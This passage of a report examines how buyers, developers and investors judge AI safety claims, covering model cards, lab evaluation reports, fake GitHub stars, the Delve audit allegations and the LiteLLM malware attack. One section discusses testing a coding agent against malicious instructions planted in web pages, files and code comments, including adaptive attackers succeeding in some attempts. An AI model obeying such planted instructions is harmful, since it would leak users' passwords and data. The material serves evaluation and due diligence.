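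Four annotators also checked each card for 39 pieces of information. They found that 96% of the cards had nothing on bias, risks and limitations, and 74% had nothing on how the model was evaluated. A card's completeness correlated much more strongly with the model's downloads (0.62) than with its accuracy (at most 0.23).

Kadasi and colleagues also reported that about 88% of authors overstated their models' performance, but that figure needs caution. About 60% of the models had no reported score. Of the rest, about 88% did worse on the researchers' three collections of text than their authors had reported, but the authors had often used different texts and hadn't said which. An honest author could report 90% on film reviews for a model that scores 60% on tweets. The finding shows that reported scores transfer badly to other data, which matters to a buyer even if nobody exaggerated. The study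 measured accuracy, not safety, so it bears on safety claims only by analogy. The analogy may make safety documents look more reliable than they are, because users can check accuracy much more easily than safety.

Other studies confirm that popular models have fuller cards. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found a strong correlation between a model's popularity and the fullness of its card. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 models and compared the top tenth by downloads with the bottom 80%. The popular models' cards had a median length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the others, and contained more code examples and more links to papers and software. But the two groups overlap a good deal. If one card were picked at random from each, the popular model's card would be longer only about 65% of the time.

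None of this shows that a longer card makes a model popular. A well-known lab has staff to write long cards and would attract downloads anyway, and Wu and colleagues did not control for the uploader's reputation. Popularity can also come first, since a developer with thousands of users has more reason to document a model.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding documentation increases a model's downloads. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared them with 92 similar models that they left alone. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write. The researchers uploaded them in two batches a week apart and counted downloads for three weeks before and after. Weekly downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison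 group. Weekly downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group.

The experiment is weak evidence that cards cause downloads. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have affected the comparison models too. If the cards did increase downloads, better models can't be the reason, because only the cards changed. People may have found the cards reassuring, or the instructions in them may have made the models easier to use.

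Authors also say more about how they built a model than about where it fails. Among the 32,111 cards from 2022 that Liang and colleagues examined, 74% had a section on training, 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. When Wu and colleagues read 18 cards for popular models in 2026, they found that 12 discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, though such a small sample of popular models is weak evidence about the rest.

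### Whether a lab's tests support its conclusion

The large labs' system cards almost always include test results. Since 2025, reviewers have questioned whether those results justify concluding that a model is safe enough to release.

In June 2025 the newsletter ailabwatch published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had ruled out dangerous abilities. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was close to the point where it could no longer measure improvement. The company concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping a novice make a known biological threat. It didn't explain how it reached that conclusion or what results would have changed it. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain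 what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They checked the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a standard they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. No company stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

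In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for instance, Google reported that the model had not reached any of the critical capability levels at which Google's policy calls for stronger safeguards. It compared the model's biology and chemistry scores with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with people's. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. A reader who saw only the comparison with older models couldn't have known that the scores were at expert level. Those scores don't prove that the model was dangerous, since answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a weapon.

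Changing a test can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI used an easier version of a virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. The test's makers later ran their recommended version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

A low score may mean only that the testers didn't get the best out of the model. According to ailabwatch, other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company counted several attempts instead of one. The newsletter admits that it picked striking examples, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that most evaluations tend to underestimate the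 worst case.

Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests couldn't support it. The evaluator METR found something similar in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which rated the risk of catastrophe from automated AI research as very low. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key area of research. A reader who judged the two companies' safety cases by whether disaster followed would have found no fault with either.

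Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies' safety teams and considered the teams' objections before publishing. They acknowledge good reasons for leaving things out. A sample question about pathogens might help an attacker or end up in a model's training data, and a company that weighs all its evidence together may find it hard to set a pass mark in advance. They suggest that such a company could still publish a non-binding list of results that would worry it. Anthropic has shared more in private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions and on passages missing from the public version.

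Reed and colleagues covered only three reports from spring 2025, and they thought reporting was becoming more detailed. The newest system cards may do better on the criteria Reed and colleagues used. A buyer can easily check whether a card states what would have changed the company's mind.

### Why length reassures

A long report shows that a company did some work, because a company that had run no tests would struggle to fill 200 pages. But a company that publishes a long report with every major model would have published one whether or not a particular filter worked, so the page count is almost no evidence about that filter (its likelihood ratio is about 1).

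Technical detail in a report supports the measurements more than the conclusion. Suppose a lab reports that its model scored 40% on a biology test, describes the questions, the scoring and the margin of error, and concludes that the model can't help a novice build a weapon. The details give readers good reason to believe the 40% figure, but no reason to think that 40% is low enough to justify the conclusion. If the lab would have drawn the same conclusion at 70%, readers can't learn anything about the result from the conclusion, however carefully the lab measured it.

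A reader without the relevant training will struggle to notice this gap because every page she understands seems to be in order. If she behaves like the participants in the weight-guessing experiment, the report's confident tone will also make her less inclined to pay someone to check it. This is an inference from studies of other kinds of advice, since none of them tested whether the length of a system card affects how much readers trust it.

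A long report can also leave out information readers need to judge it. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

### Three questions for a safety claim

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, recommends asking what exactly a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Readers can use these questions to find the gap between claim and evidence without following every technical detail.

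Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The same score is weaker support for a claim about specialised science in general, because the test omits fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives very little support to a claim about general reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings subjective. They wrote mainly about claims of ability but intend the method for claims about risk as well.

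Suppose the coding agent from the first section runs on Claude Fable 5.1, and its maker says it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages. That claim could mean at least three things.

| What the maker might be claiming | Closest test in Anthropic's system card | Does the test support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The model resists known attacks | 1,804 attacks from a fixed list | Yes, for attacks like those on the list |
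| The agent resists attackers who adapt to it | 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each | Only partly, since 12.8% of the stronger attacker's attempts succeeded with safeguards on |
| The agent is safe to use on any website with the buyer's passwords | None | No |

A salesperson can truthfully make the first claim while the buyer takes it to mean the third. The buyer can send the maker a single email asking which one it means.

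For the third question, Salaudeen and colleagues list five things to check, and all five apply to the coding agent. The buyer should ask whether the test covered every place an attacker could plant text, including files and code comments as well as web pages. She should ask whether its results match a trusted measure, such as the rate of real break-ins, though nobody has a good count of attacks that go unnoticed. She should also check that a low failure rate reflects resistance to attack, since an agent that gives up halfway through its tasks may never reach the planted text. The test scenarios should resemble her own systems. Finally, she should consider how people will use the number, because the failure rate she can accept depends on what the agent can access.

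### The case for detailed documentation

Critics could find these faults because the companies had published enough information. Reed and colleagues could compare Gemini with human experts because Google had published the scores. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that one of its biology tests had become too easy for its results to rule out danger. It used the test again for Claude 4 without repeating the warning, and ailabwatch noticed because both reports were public.

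Detailed reports also make it harder for a company to revise its position quietly. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, noted that the company had raised its risk ratings for two of four dangers, though neither went above "low". One increase followed the discovery of a safety-filter gap that the company had overlooked for eleven months. Anyone who had relied on the earlier rating could see that it had been too favourable, and why. The case also shows the limits of documentation, since a company can't report a fault it hasn't found.

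Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose, assuming it isn't leaving out the worst. Readers can't fully test that assumption, but an embarrassing admission is some evidence for it, for the same reason that a sacrifice is.

Buyers can easily punish this kind of openness by mistake. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available and passed over companies that had published too little to assess, so their list of faults covers only the companies that disclosed the most. A buyer who counts published criticisms will prefer a vendor that has published nothing. She should instead ask every vendor the same questions and count a missing answer against the vendor.

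## How developers choose AI tools: popularity, recommendations and compliance badges

A developer who needs software this afternoon usually can't send the vendor questions and wait for answers, as a company buying a coding agent can. Instead, she looks at what her colleagues use, what people say about the software online, how many others have installed it and whether its website shows a security certification. Researchers have studied most of these habits, but mainly for ordinary software and AI-written code, so their results apply to AI safety claims only by analogy.

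### What developers say they trust

Cheng, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who followed online discussions of AI coding tools in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out (*It would work for me too*, 2022). Most of the tools suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. The developers read about other people's experiences to learn what a tool could do, and used signals from other users to decide whether to trust a particular suggestion.

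The paper's title fairly summarizes the reasoning, which is sound if the other person's work resembles the developer's own. The reasoning is weaker for security, because users can't post about leaks they never noticed. Cheng and colleagues recruited only people who already took part in these communities, so the interviews can't show how common the habit was.

By 2026 developers were also reviewing changes written almost entirely by AI agents. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that another developer reviews before accepting. Each person answered matching questions about changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI.

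| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Initial trust is low or very low | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve it | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases oneself is enough to approve it | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block the change if part of it couldn't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

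Overall, 64.9% of respondents initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI-written changes more. Respondents who had reviewed many AI-written changes were only slightly less wary than those who had reviewed few.

When a person wrote the code, 77.9% of respondents said the author's track record influenced their trust. When an AI wrote it, only 32.3% said the tool's reputation did, while 57.5% mentioned the expertise of the person who had prompted it. Reviewers apparently still preferred to rely on a person's reputation rather than the tool's. This is sensible if the person has read the code and can answer questions about it, but if she has only typed a request and forwarded the result, her expertise is weak evidence that the code is correct.

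Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests when an AI had written the code (65.0% against 52.1%), but less likely to consider good tests sufficient. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." One explanation for this distrust is that the AI often writes the tests too. If it has misunderstood the task, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding, so passing them is weak evidence that the code is correct.

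Surveys of this kind record what people say they do. Rahman and colleagues also describe experiments that changed only the label on a piece of code, with mixed results. In one with 37 students, reviewers accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. In another, by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept individual revisions, and labelling them "human" or "AI" made no statistically supported difference. More complicated code, however, led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Studies of real projects have also found that many changes written by agents get no human review. A team that considers itself sceptical of AI-written code should check how often somebody reviews it.

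None of these studies varied a tool's maker and its audit results independently, so they can't show whether a developer would choose a famous company's agent that failed an audit over an unknown company's agent that passed.

### How popularity feeds itself

Suppose developers take turns choosing between two AI agents, A and B. Each tries both briefly, and a trial points to the better agent 70% of the time. The first developer's trial favours A, so she picks A. The second sees her choice, gets the same result from his own trial, and picks A too. The third developer's trial favours B, but she infers from the earlier choices that two trials favoured A, so she also picks A. Everyone after her is in the same position, so they all pick A whatever their own trials show.

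After a thousand choices, the only evidence for A is still two trials, which give a 0.84 probability that it is the better agent. A newcomer who treated the choices as independent opinions would be almost certain that A is better. Each developer behaves reasonably, and the count is misleading only because it doesn't record why people chose A. Anyone can break the sequence by publishing a test result, since later developers can then use the result as well as the choice.

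Something similar happens on GitHub, the main website where developers share code. Users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and many developers use the number of stars to decide what to install. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, followed projects month by month. When a project gained 1% more genuine stars in one month, it tended to gain about 0.36% more the next month and 0.15% more the month after, with a smaller effect later. The analysis accounted for lasting differences between projects, such as a well-known owner, but couldn't fully rule out a temporary cause, such as a good new release that attracted attention for several months.

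Popularity has some value as evidence. A widely used tool has more people to report its faults, and its users can often find help when something breaks. But stars correlate only moderately with actual use, and downloads were a poor guide even to accuracy among the Hugging Face models in the previous section.

### Stars for sale

Developers can also buy popularity. Sellers offer GitHub stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100, and some users trade stars with each other. A few companies have offered gifts in return for stars. GitHub prohibits all three practices.

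To find bought stars, He and colleagues wrote a program called StarScout and ran it on GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024. It looked for accounts that star a single project, do almost nothing else and then go quiet, and for groups of accounts that act together. It flagged groups of at least 50 accounts and ten projects in which each project received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Sellers can make an account look realistic, but they promise quick delivery, so their accounts have to act in bursts.

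Fake accounts also star famous projects, probably to look normal. To avoid blaming those projects, the researchers kept only projects that met two conditions. In at least one month, the project had to have received more than 50 suspected fake stars, making up over half of that month's stars. Suspected fake stars also had to make up more than 10% of all the stars it had ever received. The six million in the paper's title is the count before this filter. The filter left 3.81 million suspected fake stars, given by about 301,000 accounts to 18,617 projects.

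StarScout can still wrongly flag a project, but two checks suggest that it mostly works. It found 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

Fake-star campaigns grew sharply in 2024. In July, about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars showed signs of one. Most of these projects probably existed to spread malware. Their names advertised pirated software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots, and 84% were active for less than ten days. One supposed blockchain application had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect, and stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it.

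A developer looking for an established AI library is unlikely to come across this kind of malware. Only 229 of the flagged projects had published packages in the registries from which programmers normally install software. She is more likely to come across a start-up with inflated numbers. The researchers read a selection of the flagged projects that were still online and found that 23% were spam or phishing. AI projects were the next largest group, at 17%, and many of them were start-up products or code that accompanied academic papers.

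Buying stars brought little real attention. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more genuine stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. The association then turned slightly negative. The purchases may not have caused this, since an inexperienced owner might both buy stars and fail to keep users. But a developer who finds the project during those first weeks sees the inflated number.

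Developers can protect themselves fairly well by looking at activity that is harder to fake. Accounts suspected of faking popularity rarely reported bugs, proposed changes or joined discussions. Of the packages connected to flagged projects, 70% had no other package in the same registry depending on them.

### LiteLLM's stars and certificates

LiteLLM, an open-source tool from a start-up called BerriAI, gives programmers access to more than 100 AI models through a single interface. In March 2026 it had about 40,000 GitHub stars and up to 3.4 million downloads a day, according to Internet Unblock's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report. LiteLLM had also been through Y Combinator, a well-known programme that funds and trains start-ups. TechInformed found that LiteLLM's website claimed two security certifications, SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001,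 an international standard for managing information security.

Besides security, a SOC 2 report can cover a company's controls over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often several months. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous article that later became central to this case, explains who is supposed to write each part of a report.

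| Part of the report | What it contains | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The overall conclusion | The independent auditor |
| Management's assertion | A signed statement that the company's account is accurate | The company |
| System description | The company's products, infrastructure and security measures | The company |
| Controls and tests | Each control, how the auditor tested it and what the test found | The company lists the controls, and the auditor writes the tests and results |
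| Other information | Optional comments, such as why a control failed | The company |

The badge on a website reduces all this to a claim of compliance. The parts of the report that would help a buyer most are the system description, which shows what the auditor examined, and the test results, which show what the auditor did. She has to request the report and read it to see them.

The auditor's independence matters because the company being examined pays for the report and someone else relies on it. Compliance Hub observes that a start-up may buy a SOC 2 report just to satisfy a customer's purchasing questionnaire, while the customer bears the risk if the report is wrong. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may also face liability and regulatory trouble.

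*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who worked with or studied AI about simple labels for AI models, based on the European Union's energy labels. Their trust depended mostly on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was, and they disagreed about whether makers should certify themselves. One liked the label because it let him "land on a decision immediately". Another compared it to shopping for a washing machine and called it consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". The labels showed properties such as speed and energy use, so the interviews provide little direct evidence about safety badges. The paper also cites two experiments on trust labels for AI. One found that labels increased trust, and the other found no evidence that they did.

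### The allegations against Delve

LiteLLM had obtained its certifications with the help of Delve, a start-up that sells software to prepare companies for security audits. Delve had also been through Y Combinator. In July 2025 it raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners. Delve claimed to have more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries, Inc. reported.

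In December 2025, hundreds of those customers received an email saying that Delve had exposed their audit reports through a public spreadsheet, and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026, DeepDelver, who claimed to work for one of the customers, published a long article about the leaked files. It alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and passed the reports to audit firms that signed them without checking. It also alleged that Delve supplied customers with fabricated evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

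Delve denied this on 20 March, saying that it did not conduct audits or issue fake reports, and that only independent, licensed auditors issued final reports and opinions. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said the posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

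According to DeepDelver's article, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about software that scans devices for threats. That is good evidence of a shared template, but an honest firm might also use a template to describe common security measures. DeepDelver did not compare all 494 reports in full, so the figure does not show that they were otherwise identical.

The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports in the leak stated that the auditor couldn't test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customers had left. Even if each company independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about two in a million. All 259 reports also stated, with the same missing word, that there had been no security incidents. DeepDelver adds that some reports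 contained the auditor's conclusions before the audited company had supplied a description of itself.

If these counts are right, somebody put conclusions into the reports before anyone had tested the companies. Kaushik described the leaked documents as drafts, which auditors could have checked and corrected before signing, and the counts don't show whether they did. DeepDelver says the auditors didn't, while Delve says that independent auditors did their job.

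DeepDelver, the anonymous author, may hold a grudge and admits to having sent customers security policies that the author's own company knew were inaccurate. But DeepDelver published links to the leaked files. If the files are genuine, readers can search them for the repeated sentences without knowing who wrote the article. Kaushik had confirmed that a document linking to draft reports was public for a time. Claims about Delve's private conversations with customers still depend on the author's word.

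In one of those claims, a buyer describes how it talked itself into trusting Delve. During the sales call, Delve's staff kept naming customers such as Lovable, an AI coding company. They cut the price from $15,000 to $6,000, added a second certification and a 200-hour security test, and gave the buyer 24 hours to sign. The author noticed warning signs but reasoned that if Delve was good enough for Lovable, "they had to be doing something right". The author didn't know whether Lovable had checked Delve carefully or had also been impressed by an earlier customer.

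When the author later worried that the evidence would never pass an audit, Delve allegedly replied that none of its customers had ever failed one. The author took some comfort from this. A perfect pass rate could mean that Delve prepared every customer well, but it could also mean that the auditors would pass anyone, in which case passing is no evidence of good security.

### The attack on LiteLLM

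The attack began on 19 March 2026, when attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without specifying which version to use, and the same system stored the passwords for publishing new LiteLLM releases.

On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) explains that both versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. The second version was more dangerous because its malicious code ran every time Python started, even if the programmer never used LiteLLM.

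Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, discovered the malware because a bug in it crashed his computer. Having many users can help expose an attack quickly, but in this case the quick discovery was mainly due to the attackers' mistake, and popularity also gave them more victims.

According to Integrity360, the attackers then flooded the public report of the problem with spam and used accounts hijacked from maintainers to mark it as closed. A developer who relied on the maintainers' apparent verdict would have dismissed a true warning.

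LiteLLM said that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. In Integrity360's timeline, the second version appeared at 10:52 and PyPI blocked the project at 13:38, almost three hours later. At 3.4 million downloads a day, spread evenly, there would be about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 390,000 in the longer period. The malware was probably in far fewer of these downloads, since many systems are set to install a specific older version.

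The allegations concern Delve's reports in general, and nobody has shown that LiteLLM's own report was false or that an error in it let the attackers in.

A sound certificate might not have stopped the attack either. A careful auditor could have criticised the way LiteLLM stored its publishing passwords. SOC 2 criteria also cover how a company manages its suppliers, so the auditor might have asked about Trivy, but might also have counted the use of a respected security scanner in LiteLLM's favour. The attackers tampered with Trivy only five days before they reached LiteLLM, so a report covering the previous few months could not have recorded it.

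The case is therefore evidence about what buyers could infer from the badge. Before the attack, a customer who saw it could reasonably believe that an independent accountant had tested LiteLLM's controls. If the allegations are true, that belief may have been unfounded regardless of the attack. Even if the audit was perfect, a customer would have been wrong to take the badge to mean that the next week's release would be safe.

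### What customers and investors did next

Delve offered its customers free new audits and security tests on 24 March, the day of the attack. LiteLLM still displayed its two certifications the next day, according to Briefly's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM*. On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would seek new certifications with help from Vanta, another compliance company, and find independent auditors. It had paused new releases and hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate.

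LiteLLM's new certificates will address doubts about the old ones, but a buyer should ask the same questions about both. Vanta's name identifies the software LiteLLM used to prepare for the audit. The buyer also needs to know who the auditor was, which systems the audit covered and what the auditor found.

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Delve's chief operating officer, Selin Kocalar, said the two had "parted ways", while Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down (Hills, *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*). Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment in Delve and then restored the main one (Observatorio Global, *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*).

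Many people will treat Y Combinator's decision to cut ties with Delve as proof of the allegations, just as customers may have treated its earlier support as proof of quality. Both inferences depend on what Y Combinator had examined. As an investor, it had no evident reason to read Delve's audit reports when it accepted the company. It may have learned more before it cut ties, or only wanted to protect its reputation. The leaked files are better evidence than either decision.

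The attack on LiteLLM also reached companies that used it. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data, confirmed a major breach through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Meta paused its work with Mercor. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions (PYMNTS, *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*).

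At least one of those suits named only Mercor. Another also named BerriAI and Delve, according to a Business Insider report reproduced by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. That suit could test whether a company that helps produce a certificate owes anything to people downstream who never saw the certificate and had no part in choosing the software. The complaints are one side's allegations and don't establish that Delve's work contributed to the breach.

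### Asking for what is behind the badge

Quite a few customers of DeepDelver's company never opened its SOC 2 report and only recorded that it had one. Others asked for the report of a security test that the company claimed on its public page to have passed. According to DeepDelver, no such test had taken place, so the company had nothing to send and lost several deals. These customers learned more than the first group just by asking for a document, which took no special expertise.

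A buyer of the coding agent can do the same by asking for the full SOC 2 report, looking up the auditor, and checking that the description covers the systems her data will pass through. If the maker updates the software often, she should also check whether the audit covered the release process. The auditor's tests should refer to things that happened at the company. A report that describes a failed control and how the company fixed it is more convincing than one that could apply to any business.

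Even a thorough report would leave open her main question, about planted instructions. For that she needs the maker's injection tests or her own.

Stars, recommendations and certificates also describe a whole project, but developers install a particular version. LiteLLM's popularity and certifications were the same on the morning of 24 March as the day before. Whatever they thought of the company, developers whose systems were set to install an earlier version did not receive the malware.

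## How investors judge safety: founders, other investors and due diligence

Venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies, often have to decide before there is a product to try, whereas a developer can test a tool before committing to it. Investors rely on due diligence, which means checking a company's prospects and claims before investing. Researchers have measured how much time investors spend on this and which facts sway them, but their studies didn't cover AI safety claims.

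### What investors examine, and for how long

Gompers and colleagues surveyed almost 900 venture capitalists for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020). About 95% of firms called the founding team an important factor in choosing investments, and 47% called it the most important, well ahead of the product or the market. Firms reported spending an average of 118 hours on due diligence per investment, about three weeks' work for one person. That time has to cover the market, the finances and the legal position as well as the technology. An investor who spent a twentieth of it on safety would have about six hours, barely enough to read a 200-page system card.

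There is a lot of variation around the average. Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, used location data from mobile phones to estimate how long investors and start-ups spent in each other's offices before about 22,000 US deals. If a phone appeared near an investment firm on at least five working days a month for two months, they assumed it belonged to an employee. They counted the hours it spent near the start-up, and did the same for the start-up's employees.

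Investors did less checking when they faced more competition or had more deals to handle. When the number of other investors meeting a start-up doubled, the eventual investor spent 13% fewer hours in meetings. A doubling of recent deals per employee at the investment firm was associated with a 22% drop in meeting time. When the number of deals in a sector was one standard deviation above normal, meeting time was 15% to 34% lower. Fu and Taylor attribute this to the risk that a slow investor in a crowded market may lose the deal to a faster one. So when many funds compete for a company, each has probably examined it less than usual, even though an outsider may assume that each has examined it closely.

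Fu and Taylor's phone data miss video calls and reference checks, so the average of 32 hours they measured where they detected any meetings covers only part of the work. Their data also end in January 2023, before most of the AI boom. But AI has since become the kind of market in which they found less checking. ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI* forecast that AI would receive more than half of all venture money in 2025, and PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly report on the US venture industry, described fast dealmaking and a "fear of being outcompeted in AI".

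Investments that received less diligence had more extreme results, both good and bad, but mostly not lower average returns. Fu and Taylor estimate that doubling the hours spent on due diligence would add value worth about 6% of the amount invested, or close to 20% under other assumptions. That is a good return on an investor's time, but a busy fund can also skip some checks and cover its losses with gains from other investments. The users of an unsafe product can't offset their losses this way. If a hijacked coding agent leaks a customer's passwords, the success of another company in the same fund doesn't help that customer.

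### Founders and famous backers

Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017), in *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, tested which facts catch investors' attention. They worked with AngelList, a website that connects start-ups with investors, and sent about 17,000 emails describing 21 start-ups to nearly 4,500 investors. Each email showed a random selection of facts about the founders' backgrounds, the company's traction (such as sales or user numbers) and the investors who had already backed it. The researchers recorded which investors clicked to learn more.

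Investors responded strongly to information about the team. On average, traction and existing backers made no significant difference, although the least experienced investors responded to all three. This is some evidence that not everyone in venture capital follows famous names, at least when deciding which companies to look at. The responses were clicks rather than investments, and a well-known backer may matter more once an investor is weighing a price.

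Still, the experienced investors were using a reputation cue too, because the emails described the founders' backgrounds but not what they had built. Bernstein and colleagues argue that this is rational because a start-up's success depends heavily on its people. They may well be right about commercial success, but a founder's background is much weaker evidence that a particular safeguard works, because a founder who can recruit engineers and sell software may never have tried to break her own product.

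An outsider who follows famous investors is a step further from the evidence, because she has to guess what they examined. They may not have checked what she cares about. Delve's backers, for example, could have had good reasons to expect sales to grow without having read any audit reports.

### How a cascade starts

Investors can fall into what economists call an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence because of what others have done. This happened to the developers in the previous section who all picked agent A.

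Suppose half of all start-ups are good. Each investor studies the same company privately and reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. Investors decide one after another, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. They gain as much from a good company as they lose from a bad one, so they invest whenever they think the company is more likely good than bad.

| Investor | Own verdict | Probability that the company is good, from earlier decisions | Probability after adding own verdict | Decision |
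|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Good | 0.50 | 0.70 | Invests |
| Second | Good | 0.70 | 0.84 | Invests |
| Third | Bad | 0.84 | 0.70 | Invests |
| Fourth | Bad | 0.84 | 0.70 | Invests |

The third investor reaches a bad verdict, but it cancels only one of the two good verdicts before it, so she invests anyway, and so does everyone after her. Anyone looking at the list of backers sees four votes of confidence, even though two of the four verdicts were bad.

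If the first two investors had disagreed, their verdicts would have cancelled out and the third would have started again at even odds (assuming that the second follows his own verdict when the evidence is balanced). A cascade therefore begins with the first pair who agree. Both members of a pair are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so about 16% of cascades go the wrong way, whether 20 or 200 investors join. If 21 investors instead published their private verdicts and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time. Cascades can also run against a company, and two early refusals could leave a start-up unfunded even if its safeguard is excellent.

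As with the developers, a published test result can stop a cascade, and so can an investor who knows more than the others. If the third investor had tested the product thoroughly enough to be right 90% of the time, an unfavourable result would have cut the probability to 0.38, and she would have declined. Later investors who knew how thorough her test was would then have had reason to reconsider. Investors can also prevent cascades by sharing their findings as well as their decisions.

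Prices also help, an advantage investors have over developers choosing free software. Suppose a stake pays 100 if the company is good and nothing otherwise. After two investments, a fair price is 84. An investor with an unfavourable verdict values the stake at 70 and declines, while one with a favourable verdict values it at 93 and buys, so each decision again reveals the investor's own verdict. Within a single funding round, though, investors usually pay the same price, so the price can't adjust until the next round. Even then, it corrects only beliefs about what the stake will pay, so a fairly priced company can still have an unsafe product if the dangers would fall on people who own no shares.

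This is a model, and nobody has shown that particular AI funding rounds were cascades. A long list of investors could also mean that several of them looked carefully and liked what they found, and nobody can tell from the list alone which happened.

### What investors say about AI risk

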